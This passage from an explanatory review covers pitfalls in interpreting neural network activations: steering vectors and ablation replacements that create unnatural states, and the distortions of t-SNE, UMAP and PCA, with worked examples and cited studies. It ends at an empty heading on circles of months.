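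Recent methods try to adapt steering to each input. *IDEEA* (2026) calls using one vector for every input a central limitation and matches the vector to the input. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a fixed steering strength can be too high for some inputs and too low for others, and tries to predict from the model's internal activity whether a steering attempt will succeed.

### States that only an intervention produces

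Adding a steering vector v to an activation almost always gives a vector that no prompt can produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved this for difference-in-means vectors, assuming a network with smooth activation functions and ordinary random initialisation. There are only countably many prompts, and a shifted activation has zero probability of exactly matching one of their activations. The same holds for a random vector, so the result isn't specific to averages. The theorem also doesn't establish how close the shifted activation is to the nearest one a prompt can produce, which matters more.

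Distance alone can't show whether the difference is a problem. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish harmless differences from harmful ones. A difference is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. For instance, if the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, adding a vector u with Wu = 0 to h doesn't change the result. A difference is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind, and so misleads researchers about how the network normally works. Whether a difference is harmful can also depend on the claim researchers are making.

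They illustrate a hidden pathway with a small network. An activation has four numbers (h1, h2, h3, h4), and the next layer has three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h1 + 0.25h2 + 0.5h4 − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h2 − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network assigns an input to class A if the three outputs sum to more than zero. Each class has two kinds of input, and the mean of A minus the mean of B is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The same formulas give the last row of the table, the mean of class A.

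| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, plus v | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, plus v | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Mean of A: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

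Adding v moves both kinds of B into class A, so the vector works perfectly when judged by outputs alone. But for the first kind, the whole total comes from unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. For the second kind, it comes from unit 1, which is also active for real members of A.

As a safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the altered activation to the nearest weighted average of real A activations. This removes the effect in this network, which they take as confirmation that the departure caused it. But in both cases the nearest weighted average is the mean of A, which the network doesn't assign to class A either. The safeguard therefore also rejects the second case, although that case relied on a normal unit.

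Inserting a vector can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the altered activation produces class A while a separate context signal is weak, but a third class once that signal passes 0.75. With natural activations, a signal below 1 would not produce the third class. Someone who tested the vector in only a few contexts could easily miss this effect.

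Grant and colleagues tested whether departures from natural activations occur in practice by adding mean differences to activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct in 100 contexts. The modified activations lay further from the natural ones than a comparison set of natural activations did. They stress that this doesn't invalidate the method, and they demonstrated hidden pathways only in small constructed networks. In another synthetic experiment, they used learned interventions instead of mean differences, and the interventions that departed further from natural activations transferred less well to new classes.

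### How far effective vectors push

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied function vectors, which are made by averaging the outputs of selected attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One such prompt might contain ten English words with their Spanish translations, followed by a word to translate. If the translations are shuffled, the prompt no longer demonstrates the task, but adding the function vector to the model's activations can restore the correct answer.

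If the vector worked by recreating the model's normal state, both the real activation from the correct prompt and a vector at most as long as the natural difference between the two prompts' activations should work too. The table gives the effects on 64 new prompts per model, scaled so that 1 equals the gain from inserting the real activations at the chosen layer and every later one.

| Change to the last token at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
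|---|---|---|
| Insert the real activation | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the mean vector at natural size | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add the mean vector at its usual strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |

At their usual strength, the function vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or a negative one, so direction mattered. In Qwen, three other vectors of the same length worked at least as well as the function vector: the natural difference for the prompt itself, an average of such differences from other prompts, and the function vector for another task. A random vector had an effect of 0.175.

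These vectors don't recreate the natural activation at that layer. But the researchers chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results don't show how common this mismatch is. The normal state may also be spread over several tokens or layers, which would explain why the real activation had so little effect on its own.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (2026) proposes that later layers pull a disturbed activation back towards natural ones, and that steering works by pushing it into a different natural region. That fits the failure of the small vectors. But when Shih and colleagues added a vector and subtracted it a few layers later, the task-specific effect disappeared. If the activation had already settled into a new region, the effect should have survived.

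Steering in a straight line may be part of the problem. Suppose a model's activations for the seven days of the week lie on a circle. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, and the mean of all seven days is the centre, which represents no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight steering with steering along a curved surface fitted to real activations, using questions such as which day is four days after Monday. Outputs from the curved path were much closer to those the model produces without intervention.

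### Mean ablation or another input's activation

Mean ablation has several alternatives. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls an arbitrary value, because there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another, randomly chosen input. Counterfactual ablation uses a deliberately chosen input instead, such as the same sentence with different names.

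Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons why replacing a component's output can harm the model. The replacement deletes information about the current input, which is the effect researchers want to measure. It can also insert misleading information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. The model may then treat the input as a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant output that does the least damage.

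They tested this on GPT-2-small with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant did 33 per cent as much damage as the mean, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 11 per cent as much as zero. Since the best constant also carries no information about the input, the extra damage from the other methods must come from spoofing. By this measure, at least two thirds of the damage from mean ablation at a typical component came from the inserted mean itself.

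Resampling did more damage than the mean even though it inserts real outputs, partly because the resampled output adds its own variance. If the model's output depends linearly on the component and the error is squared, replacing A(x) with its mean produces an average error proportional to the variance of A. Replacing it with an independent draw produces twice that error. The greater damage therefore doesn't show that the mean is the more natural replacement.

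A real output can also be unnatural when it is combined with activations from another input. In the toy network from the first section, the later unit gave 0 on both real activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), but 0.75 on their mean. Replacing one real activation entirely with the other leaves the output at 0. But replacing only the first number turns (1, 0) into (0, 0), and the unit again outputs 0.75 because the two numbers are equal, as they are in the mean. Grant and colleagues proved that if the natural activations fill a convex region, some mixtures of this kind fall outside it, unless the region is a box aligned with the axes.

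The choice of replacement can change a study's findings:

- In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), resampling gave a known circuit (a set of components thought to perform a task) a lower score than mean ablation did. The score under mean ablation also rose with the number of prompts in the mean.
- *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2-small's attention heads by single ablations to find those that act as backups for others. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the ranking scored 0.603 with zero, 0.691 with resampling and 0.753 with the mean.
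- *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that circuits had a small advantage on the kind of input used to discover them. The advantage was significant in every model under resampling, but in none under mean ablation, and it vanished under zero ablation. The paper attributes it to the resampled activations, not to real specialisation.

Replacing every output with the same mean also changes the output by different amounts on different prompts. Suppose a neuron outputs 8 on one true statement and 4 on its false counterpart, and 4 on another true statement and 0 on its counterpart. The mean of all four outputs is 4. Inserting it gives the first true statement the value of its false counterpart, but leaves the second unchanged. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, express this as a dose, λ = 2(m − r)/Δ, where r is the inserted value, m the midpoint of the pair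 and Δ the counterpart's value minus the original. (This λ is not the steering multiplier.) A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's signal unchanged, 0 removes it and −1 reverses it. In the example, the mean has a dose of −1 for the first true statement and +1 for the second.

Ahmad and colleagues' experiments also suggest that an ablation can cause surprising changes without activating a previously idle pathway. Other researchers had found that later components seemed to compensate when an earlier one was ablated. In four models that judged statements true or false, Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal of one or two important neurons and measured how 81 later directions responded. For 68 of them, the contribution to the answer changed roughly in proportion to the dose. Of these, 52 opposed the signal, and their opposition shrank as the signal weakened. This ordinary response can look like compensation.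 The proportional pattern holds only between doses of −1 and +1, and the researchers picked directions linked to words for truth and falsehood, so these shares may differ elsewhere.

### What successful steering establishes

A vector can be useful even if adding it never gives a natural activation, as long as it moves nearly every held-out prompt the right way without damaging the rest of the output. On the best of Braun and colleagues' datasets, only 3 per cent of prompts moved the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found that vectors that worked on one kind of prompt often kept working under different instructions, though usually less well and not for every behaviour. Users need the whole distribution of effects, because a dependable vector and a harmful one can both have a mean effect of +1.

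If steering works on held-out prompts, then changing the activation in this way changes the output, but the model may not make the same change when it produces the behaviour unaided. In Grant and colleagues' network, the altered activations always reached the right class, but half of them did so through a unit that no natural input activates. Failure is equally hard to interpret, because a model might represent a behaviour in a way that no single direction captures.

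In another experiment by Shih and colleagues, an averaged edit did seem to change a state that the model uses. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They computed the mean activation for each state and used the difference between two means to flip that bit, leaving the written text unchanged. The model then applied the next move to the altered state on 80 per cent of test items under one set of rules and 91 per cent under another, compared with about 2 per cent after random edits of the same kind. Changing the next move changed the result accordingly. Inserting the state from one real example worked as well as the average, so the effect did not depend on averaging.

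The function vectors did not pass a comparable test. When the researchers kept the task but swapped the labels for its answers, the unmodified models used the new labels, but the vectors' effect did not reverse. Part of the effect remained tied to the old labels, as if the vectors were making particular words more likely instead of setting up the task.

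## Two-dimensional maps made with t-SNE and UMAP

Researchers can avoid averaging by plotting each activation as its own dot on a plane. They make most of these maps with t-SNE or UMAP, and activation atlases use such maps for their layouts. Each dot represents a real activation, so any artifact is in how the dots are arranged. For example, a map may show a gap between two groups, or a smooth path from one to the other, that is absent from the original activations.

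A plane can't reproduce most arrangements of high-dimensional points exactly. At most three points on a plane can all be the same distance from one another, whereas 513 can in a space of 512 dimensions. t-SNE and UMAP are designed to keep near neighbours together, and they don't preserve most of the longer distances.

### How t-SNE places the dots

t-SNE first turns the distances in the original space into probabilities. For each point i, it gives every other point j the probability

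p(j|i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between i and j, and the sum runs over all points except i. Points close to i get high probabilities, and σ_i sets how quickly the probability falls with distance.

Users set the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each point should have, and the algorithm finds the σ_i that produces it. A point that spreads its probability evenly over 30 others has a perplexity of 30, a common default. Points in sparse regions get a larger σ_i, so the map largely loses differences in density. The algorithm then combines the two conditional probabilities for each pair of points into p_ij = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n, where n is the number of points.

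For two dots a distance r_ij apart on the map, t-SNE uses a different formula:

q_ij = (1 + r_ij²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + r_kl²)⁻¹

The sum runs over all pairs of dots. This formula has a heavy tail, meaning it falls slowly with distance. As r grows from 1 to 5, 1/(1 + r²) falls by a factor of 13, while the bell curve exp(−r²/2) falls by a factor of about 160,000. Dots that are unlikely neighbours have to move far apart before q_ij is small enough, which leaves wide gaps on the map.

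Finally, t-SNE moves the dots step by step to reduce the mismatch Σ p_ij log(p_ij / q_ij), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. The mismatch is especially large when likely neighbours are far apart on the map. In the early steps the algorithm multiplies every p_ij by a constant such as 4 or 12, which pulls neighbours into tight clumps. The dots can settle into many different arrangements, depending on where they start.

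UMAP links each point to its nearest neighbours and then arranges the dots so that linked ones stay close. Both t-SNE and UMAP resemble physical systems in which neighbours attract each other and all dots repel. In their review *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain that UMAP's attraction is stronger, which makes its clusters more compact and pronounced. Other differences, such as how the two algorithms weight the links, matter little.

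### The same map from strong and weak clusters

In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) asked what can be inferred from a map about the underlying data. One of their measures of separation is the silhouette score. A point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score of a data set is the average over its points. It is close to 1 for tight groups that are far apart, 0 if the groups are no further apart than their own members, and negative if they overlap.

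Suppose a data set has two groups, with distances of 1 within each group and 2 between them. Adding 100 to every squared distance changes the values from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104.

| | Original data | After adding 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distances within and between groups | 1 and 4 | 101 and 104 |
| Distances within and between groups | 1 and 2 | 10.05 and 10.20 |
| Silhouette score | 0.5 | about 0.015 |
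| Probability of a neighbour in the same group, relative to one in the other (2σ² = 1) | 20 | 20 |

The distances now barely separate the groups, but the map is the same. Adding 100 to every squared distance multiplies the numerator of p(j|i) and every term in its denominator by exp(−100/2σ²), which cancels. Only the difference between the squared distances matters, and it is 3 in both cases. The perplexity is also unchanged, so the algorithm picks the same σ_i.

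The heavy tail then widens the gap between the groups. If two dots in the same group are 0.5 apart, a dot in the other group has to be about 4.9 away to reproduce the ratio of 20. The distance between groups is therefore about ten times the distance within a group on the map, whereas it was twice as long in the original data and only 1.5 per cent longer in the altered data.

Real data can have this form. If each point has an extra dimension of its own, in which its value is √50 and every other point's is 0, the squared distance between any two points grows by 50 + 50 = 100. Independent noise spread over many dimensions has nearly the same effect. t-SNE has an advantage here, because it can find groups that noise would otherwise hide. When Bergam and colleagues generated two groups of points in spaces of 250 to 4,000 dimensions, the distances became more alike as the number of dimensions grew,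 but the map hardly changed.

Whether t-SNE should ignore the added distance therefore depends on what that distance represents. If it is noise that doesn't affect the network's later layers, the map may give a good idea of what those layers respond to. But if the later layers use it, two members of one cluster may differ almost as much in their effect on those layers as members of different clusters.

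Bergam and colleagues proved that any data set divided into groups of at least two points has an impostor with exactly the same possible t-SNE maps at every perplexity, but with a silhouette score that can be any chosen fraction of the original's. They built one from measurements of 2,638 blood cells, and its map was hard to tell apart from the original's. The impostor keeps the order of the distances, so each cell still has the same nearest neighbours. The clusters on its map correspond to something in the data, but the map doesn't show how weak they are.

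Nearly identical data can also give very different maps. Shrinking a data set and then adding a constant to the squared distances between its points can make the points almost equally far apart, but neither step changes its t-SNE maps. Two data sets with different maps can therefore be made nearly identical while keeping their maps, and any map that t-SNE can produce can come from nearly equidistant points. Starting from 200 equidistant points, Bergam and colleagues obtained very different maps by changing the squared distances by no more than about 1 per cent.

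They chose those alterations deliberately, so the result doesn't show that random noise usually produces neat clusters. But distances in high-dimensional data are often nearly equal, so the same problem can arise with real data.

### Hidden outliers and an added point

t-SNE can't show an extreme outlier. However remote a point is, its neighbour probabilities add up to 1, so the algorithm has to place its dot reasonably near some others. Bergam and colleagues proved that in a large map the gap between one dot and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest (counting any width below 1 as 1). In their experiments it was seldom more than 0.2 times. In a set of 5,050 financial records, t-SNE mixed the 50 fraudulent ones in with the others, while a plot of the first two principal components, the directions of greatest variation, kept most of them apart. A very unusual activation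 could likewise look ordinary on a map.

A point in the middle of the data can distort the map much more. The team drew 400 points from two groups in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added a single point at the mean of the data, the clusters disappeared. In high dimensions, the mean is often closer to each point than the points are to one another, as it was in the toy network with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1). The added point therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of most points and reduces the probability that t-SNE assigns to their real neighbours.

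The proof covers a perplexity of 1, where only the nearest neighbour counts. In the first data set, all squared distances between points are 1, so the silhouette score is 0. In the second, they are 1 within two groups and 3 between them, so the score is 0.42. The squared distance from the mean to every point is just under 0.5 in the first data set and just under 1 in the second. Adding the mean to each data set therefore makes it every point's nearest neighbour, so the two data sets have the same maps.

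Experiments at ordinary perplexities showed similar damage, even with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to one added point, but several could change the shapes of its clusters. The team also tested t-SNE on a language model's vectors for 2,225 BBC news articles. Adding 220 points between the natural groups roughly halved the articles' silhouette score on the map, whereas adding 1,100 distant outliers caused no such drop. Including mean activations as landmarks in a t-SNE map is therefore risky, because they can rearrange the real activations.

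### When real clusters do appear

*An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) proved that t-SNE shows clusters correctly, with high probability, if they are round and well separated. A cluster is round if the squared distances between its points are mostly close to one value, b. No two points may have a squared distance much smaller than b, and each point must have at least 51 per cent of its cluster within a squared distance of b. Clusters are well separated if the squared distance between points in different clusters exceeds the larger of the two clusters' b values by a margin that grows with the logarithm of the total number of points. On the resulting map, any two dots in the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from a dot in another cluster.

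These conditions allow for a lot of noise. For bell-shaped clusters in d dimensions, the centres need to be only about d^(1/4) apart, ignoring logarithmic factors, although each cluster has a radius of about d^(1/2). In 10,000 dimensions, clusters with a radius of about 100 need centres only on the order of 10 apart.

The guarantee is that clusters in data meeting its conditions will appear on the map. It doesn't imply that every cluster on a map is well separated in the data, and it doesn't cover data that fail the conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked the conditions on seven data sets with known clusters, and all seven violated the separation condition. Two of these were standard t-SNE benchmarks, so the algorithm can probably work well without the guarantee. But in five large real data sets, including three of the seven,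 t-SNE failed to show clusters that were plain in the neighbour probabilities. For the three smallest of the five, varying the perplexity from 10 to 150 didn't help. Better optimisers often further reduced the mismatch that t-SNE minimises but didn't reveal the clusters, so the fault lay in that measure of mismatch.

### The dispute in single-cell genomics

The best-documented argument over these maps is in biology, where researchers measure the activity of thousands of genes in each cell, which gives one long vector per cell, and use t-SNE or UMAP to look for cell types. *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (Chari and Pachter, 2023) argues that such maps are counterproductive even for exploration.

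The average Jaccard distance between a cell's 30 nearest neighbours before mapping and its 30 nearest afterwards was consistently above 0.7. This distance is 0 if the two sets match and 1 if they share nothing, and at 0.7 a cell keeps about 14 of its 30 neighbours. Groups of mutually close cells and groups of mutually distant ones looked equally spread out on the map. In another test, two methods of merging data from different experiments mixed the cells about equally well in the original space, but on the maps the cells looked mixed for one method and clearly separated for the other.

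To argue that these maps distort the data, Chari and Pachter wrote Picasso, a program that arranges cells in any chosen shape, such as an elephant. By their two measures, the elephant preserved the distances between cell types and the spread within each type about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced the result but rejected the measures because they don't measure whether cells of the same type stay together. On t-SNE and UMAP maps, a cell's neighbours predicted its type correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with less than 62 per cent for the elephant and for a plot of two principal components. The maps kept between 15 and 40 per cent of each cell's ten nearest neighbours, and the other two plots kept less than 5 per cent. Most of the neighbours on the maps were therefore new, but they tended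 to be of the same type as the cell.

This is a good answer to the claim that the maps are arbitrary. One weakness is that the cell-type labels came from clustering the same data, so the maps may only match another algorithm's output. Lause and colleagues therefore simulated cells with known types and reached the same conclusions. They also found much higher silhouette scores on the maps than in the original space, and took this as a sign that the original distances are unreliable in high dimensions. The later proof about t-SNE makes that inference doubtful, because the score can also rise when the clusters are weak.

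Both sides agree that the maps distort distances and that nobody should base further calculations on them. They disagree about whether the maps are a good source of hypotheses. In a review, de Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's creators, argue that they are. Maps have led them to unexpected clusters of retracted papers, and to duplicated samples and incorrect labels. On a map of 485,900 Wikipedia paragraphs, made from a language model's vectors, the clusters matched topics such as mathematics and video games. But de Bodt and colleagues also advise researchers to test every such hypothesis by other means, and never to support a definitive claim with the map itself.

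*Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings* still calls the methods controversial. Among the faults it lists are exaggerated differences between clusters and developmental paths that do not exist.

### Maps of networks read as structure

Interpretability researchers have drawn similar conclusions from maps of activations and of the directions learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) maps the outputs of attention components, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, in GPT-2 and LLaMa. In the middle layers, the attention and MLP outputs occupied separate regions.

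This separation is fairly well supported. It appeared in every repetition of UMAP and in plots of principal components, which don't rely on neighbours. The principal component plots showed activations averaged over many texts, which would make the groups look tighter, but the UMAP maps showed individual activations. The positions of stray dots were less reliable. In three of six maps of LLaMa, a few distant dots squeezed the others together, severely in one case. The separation doesn't show whether later layers treat the two kinds of output differently.

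In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UMAP to map SAE directions from 26 layers of the language model Gemma 2 2B, selecting those whose written descriptions matched everyday concepts. The directions formed one dense mass in early layers, two large clusters in middle layers and a more connected structure in later layers. The researchers suggested that the model starts with broad representations, refines them into specialised concepts and then integrates them.

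They also built a graph in the original space by covering the directions with small balls and linking balls that shared members. In the middle layers, this graph showed several smaller clusters that UMAP had missed. It also showed that UMAP had distorted the relation between two directions for music albums, which were nearest neighbours in the original space. By default, a ball may contain at most five directions, which could account for some of the small clusters. Checking the splitting and rejoining therefore requires measuring separation in the original space of each layer.

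Sometimes the map is made from another model's vectors instead of the network's own activations. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) takes the words that describe SAE features, turns them into vectors with a separate language model, compresses these with UMAP and clusters the result. The clusters therefore partly reflect how the second model groups words. The paper describes a progression from simple visual properties at layer 5 to the most abstract concepts at layer 20. This is open to interpretation, since the topics for images at layer 20 include "foot" and "head", which many people would call concrete. De Bodt and colleagues consider clustering after UMAP promising when UMAP keeps five to ten dimensions, but say that the approach needs more validation.

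*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) uses maps more modestly, in a tool that arranges descriptions of SAE features so that people can browse them at several levels of detail. A misplaced feature does little harm if the user then examines the feature itself.

### What to measure and which settings to vary

The most useful check is to measure the supposed structure in the original space. For a cluster, we can calculate the silhouette score and compare typical distances within and between groups. If these distances were 10.05 and 10.20, for example, we would see that they are nearly equal, which is not visible on the map. Clustering the original activations without using the map also helps, but it is a weaker test than it seems. Chari and Pachter point out that common software gives the same list of neighbours to both the clustering algorithm and the mapping algorithm, so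 both can produce the same error.

To check an individual dot, we can count how many of its original neighbours remain nearby. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* describes how to flag unreliable positions and choose better settings. On genetic maps, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two, according to de Bodt and colleagues. An activation that combines two features could similarly appear to have only one of them, so it is worth checking its distances to both groups.

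The main setting to vary is the perplexity in t-SNE or the number of neighbours in UMAP. When Chari and Pachter raised this setting from 5 to 50, some groups of cells that had seemed specific to one experimental condition merged into groups shared by both. The measure of distance also matters, because Euclidean distance, unlike cosine distance, depends on the lengths of activations. Ning and colleagues often left out the first token of each text because its activations are so long that they can obscure everything else.

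Researchers should also repeat the analysis with different random seeds and different preprocessing, such as keeping more principal components. *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics* (Kobak and Berens, 2019) recommends using principal components instead of random numbers for the starting positions, to represent the overall layout more faithfully. A fixed start makes maps more repeatable, but repeatability doesn't make them more accurate.

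Checking that clusters persist across settings can rule out some accidents of a single run, but it can't show whether the clusters are weak in the data. The impostor data sets give the same maps as the originals at every perplexity, so someone who varied only perplexity would find the clusters stable.

### Why a path on a map may not be a path in the network

A smooth path on a map usually passes through dots from different inputs. At most, it shows that activations change gradually from one kind of input to another. It doesn't show a sequence that the network goes through for a single input. When the network processes a photograph of a beach, it doesn't first produce the activations for a photograph of water and then those for a photograph of wet sand.

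Even that may be false, because short steps on the map can be long in the original space. In the example with 100 added, members of the same group are 10.05 apart, and members of different groups are 10.20 apart. A path that looks like small steps on the map would consist of jumps almost as long as any in the data. Maps can also break up a path that really is continuous. Chari and Pachter used UMAP to flatten a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, and with some settings it split the sheet into separate islands.

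A graph of neighbours in the original space is a safer guide than a two-dimensional map. Yan and colleagues used such a graph to trace a route from computer science to mathematics through overlapping groups of SAE directions. Each step joins directions that are close in the original space, but the route still doesn't describe a sequence of operations by the network. To find out what the network does between two activations, one has to construct intermediate activations in the original space and run the later layers on them, although there may be no input that produces them.

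Some paths follow a single process. In *Landscape of Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025) studied language models that reason step by step about multiple-choice questions. After each step, they recorded how improbable the model found each possible answer, and they used t-SNE to map these values. The order of the dots therefore matches the order of the reasoning steps, although the dots represent the model's assessment of the answers and not its activations.

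The shape of the path is less reliable. Zhou and colleagues defined its speed as the straight-line distance from start to finish divided by the path's total length. Across four methods of reasoning, higher speed went with higher accuracy. The slowest method had a speed of 0.198 and an accuracy of 75.8 per cent, and the fastest had a speed of 0.322 and an accuracy of 84.4 per cent. They write that they validated all their core claims in the original space, but they calculated speed from positions on the map, where t-SNE can stretch some steps and shrink others. The same ratio would be easy to calculate from the original lists.

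They did use the original lists to test whether incorrect reasoning settles on an answer too early. For each chain of reasoning, they estimated the factor by which the distance to its end point changed at each step. The average factor was between 0.975 and 0.989 for incorrect chains and between 1.002 and 1.026 for correct ones, so only the incorrect chains steadily approached their end points.

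## Principal components and cluster centres as stand-ins for activations

Some summaries can replace an activation inside the network, whereas two-dimensional maps are mainly for viewing. Principal component analysis (PCA) describes each activation by its position along a few directions, and k-means clustering replaces it with the centre of its group. Both give a vector of the original length, so researchers can put it back into the network and check whether the output changes.

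### What components and cluster centres leave out

PCA first subtracts the mean from every activation. The first principal component is the direction along which the results vary most, as Dyer and Kording (2023) explain in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*. The second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variance, and so on. If we keep k components, an activation h becomes

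ĥ = m + Σ ((h − m) · v_j) v_j

where m is the mean, v_j is the j-th component, scaled to length 1, and the sum runs from 1 to k. The squared length of h − m splits exactly into a part that PCA keeps and a part that it discards. The directions that keep the most variance therefore also give the smallest average squared error.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is closely related to principal component analysis and works on any table of numbers. If we subtract the mean first, it gives the principal components. Without this step, its first direction maximises the sum of squared projections instead of the variance, and often points roughly towards the mean.

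In k-means, the user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm starts with k provisional centres, assigns each activation to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its group, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. Replacing each activation with its group's centre discards all differences within the group. The algorithm returns k groups even when the data contain no separate clusters.

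In the toy network with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), one principal component reproduces both activations exactly, and so do two cluster centres. A single cluster centre replaces both with their mean, (0.5, 0.5), which excites a unit that no input excites.

A principal component can explain most of the variance in activations and still have no effect on the next layer. Suppose an activation consists of two uncorrelated numbers with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1. If the next layer multiplies the first by 0 and the second by 1,000, the leading component explains 99.99 per cent of the variance but does not affect that layer's output.

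The results of all three methods depend on the inputs the researcher samples. If every photograph shows a dog, the leading components describe differences between dogs. If half show cars, the first component will probably separate dogs from cars, and the differences between breeds may end up among the discarded components. Very different datasets can also share the same components, as Dyer and Kording illustrate with a single oval cloud of points, a mixture of several clouds, and a line drawing of a dinosaur.

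### Arches and waves from unstructured data

PCA can produce a neat curve from pure noise if the noise accumulates, as in a random walk where each step is equally likely to go in any direction. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the path turns by about 90 degrees at every step. If each step has length 1, two points 100 steps apart are separated by a distance of about √100 = 10.

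Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved that the path of a high-dimensional random walk looks smooth when projected onto its principal components. At step t of a walk of n steps, the position along the k-th component is proportional to cos(πkt/n), and that component explains 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

| Component | Share of variance | Movement during the walk |
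|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | From one end to the other |
| 2 | 15% | Out and back |
| 3 | 7% | One and a half cycles |

If θ = πt/n, the first two positions are proportional to cos θ and cos 2θ. Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting the second against the first gives a parabola, which looks like an arch. The formulas hold in the limit of long walks and many more dimensions than steps, but they matched a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions almost perfectly.

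The arch appears because PCA fits its directions to the particular walk. PCA on a second random walk would produce the same arch, but along different directions. If we projected the second walk onto the components of the first, we would see only a small, irregular wander. We can therefore check for this effect by finding the components with one set of inputs and plotting another set along them.

Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also studied walks that a force pulls back towards a central point. A weak pull barely changed the curves. A pull strong enough to erase the influence of earlier positions many times over during the walk made them unrecognisable. The arches therefore depend on points that are close in the sequence also being close in space.

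The same arches appeared when the researchers tracked the roughly 25 million weights, or learned numbers, of the image classifier ResNet-50 during training. The main difference from a random walk was that the first component explained more of the variance, which suggests a steady drift. The trained network classified 71 per cent of its validation images correctly, so arches can appear when a network is learning as well as when its weights move at random.

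Smooth signals can produce similar patterns in neuroscience. Dyer and Kording were commenting on a 2023 paper by Shinn, *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis*, which shows that PCA yields wave-like components when signals vary smoothly in time or space, or when copies of a signal are slightly shifted, even if nothing in the data oscillates. *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* works through a simple case in which every neuron responds with the same bump of activity z(t), at a slightly different time. If neuron i has strength a_i and a small time shift τ_i, its response is approximately

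a_i z(t + τ_i) ≈ a_i z(t) + a_i τ_i z′(t)

The slope z′ is positive while the bump rises and negative while it falls, so PCA finds a second component that resembles one cycle of a wave, though no neuron produced that wave. The paper suggests that two of the components in its own recordings, from a working memory experiment, arose this way.

The same mistake is easy to make with language models, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. *The purposeful drunkard*, a post on the forum LessWrong, warns that plots of activations from layer to layer can therefore look like random walks. The first two principal components of a random walk produce a curve that the author has seen others interpret as two behaviours, one that develops steadily with depth and one that peaks in the middle layers and then fades.

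A commenter on the post suggests shuffling the data repeatedly to see how much variance the leading components explain by chance. But shuffling removes each point's dependence on the one before it, which is what produces the arch, so a random walk would pass this test easily. Comparing the data with random walks of the same step lengths would be a stricter test. Another commenter cautions against dismissing every arch, because the turning point of the second component can coincide with a real midpoint in a network's development.

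### Circles of months and arches of years

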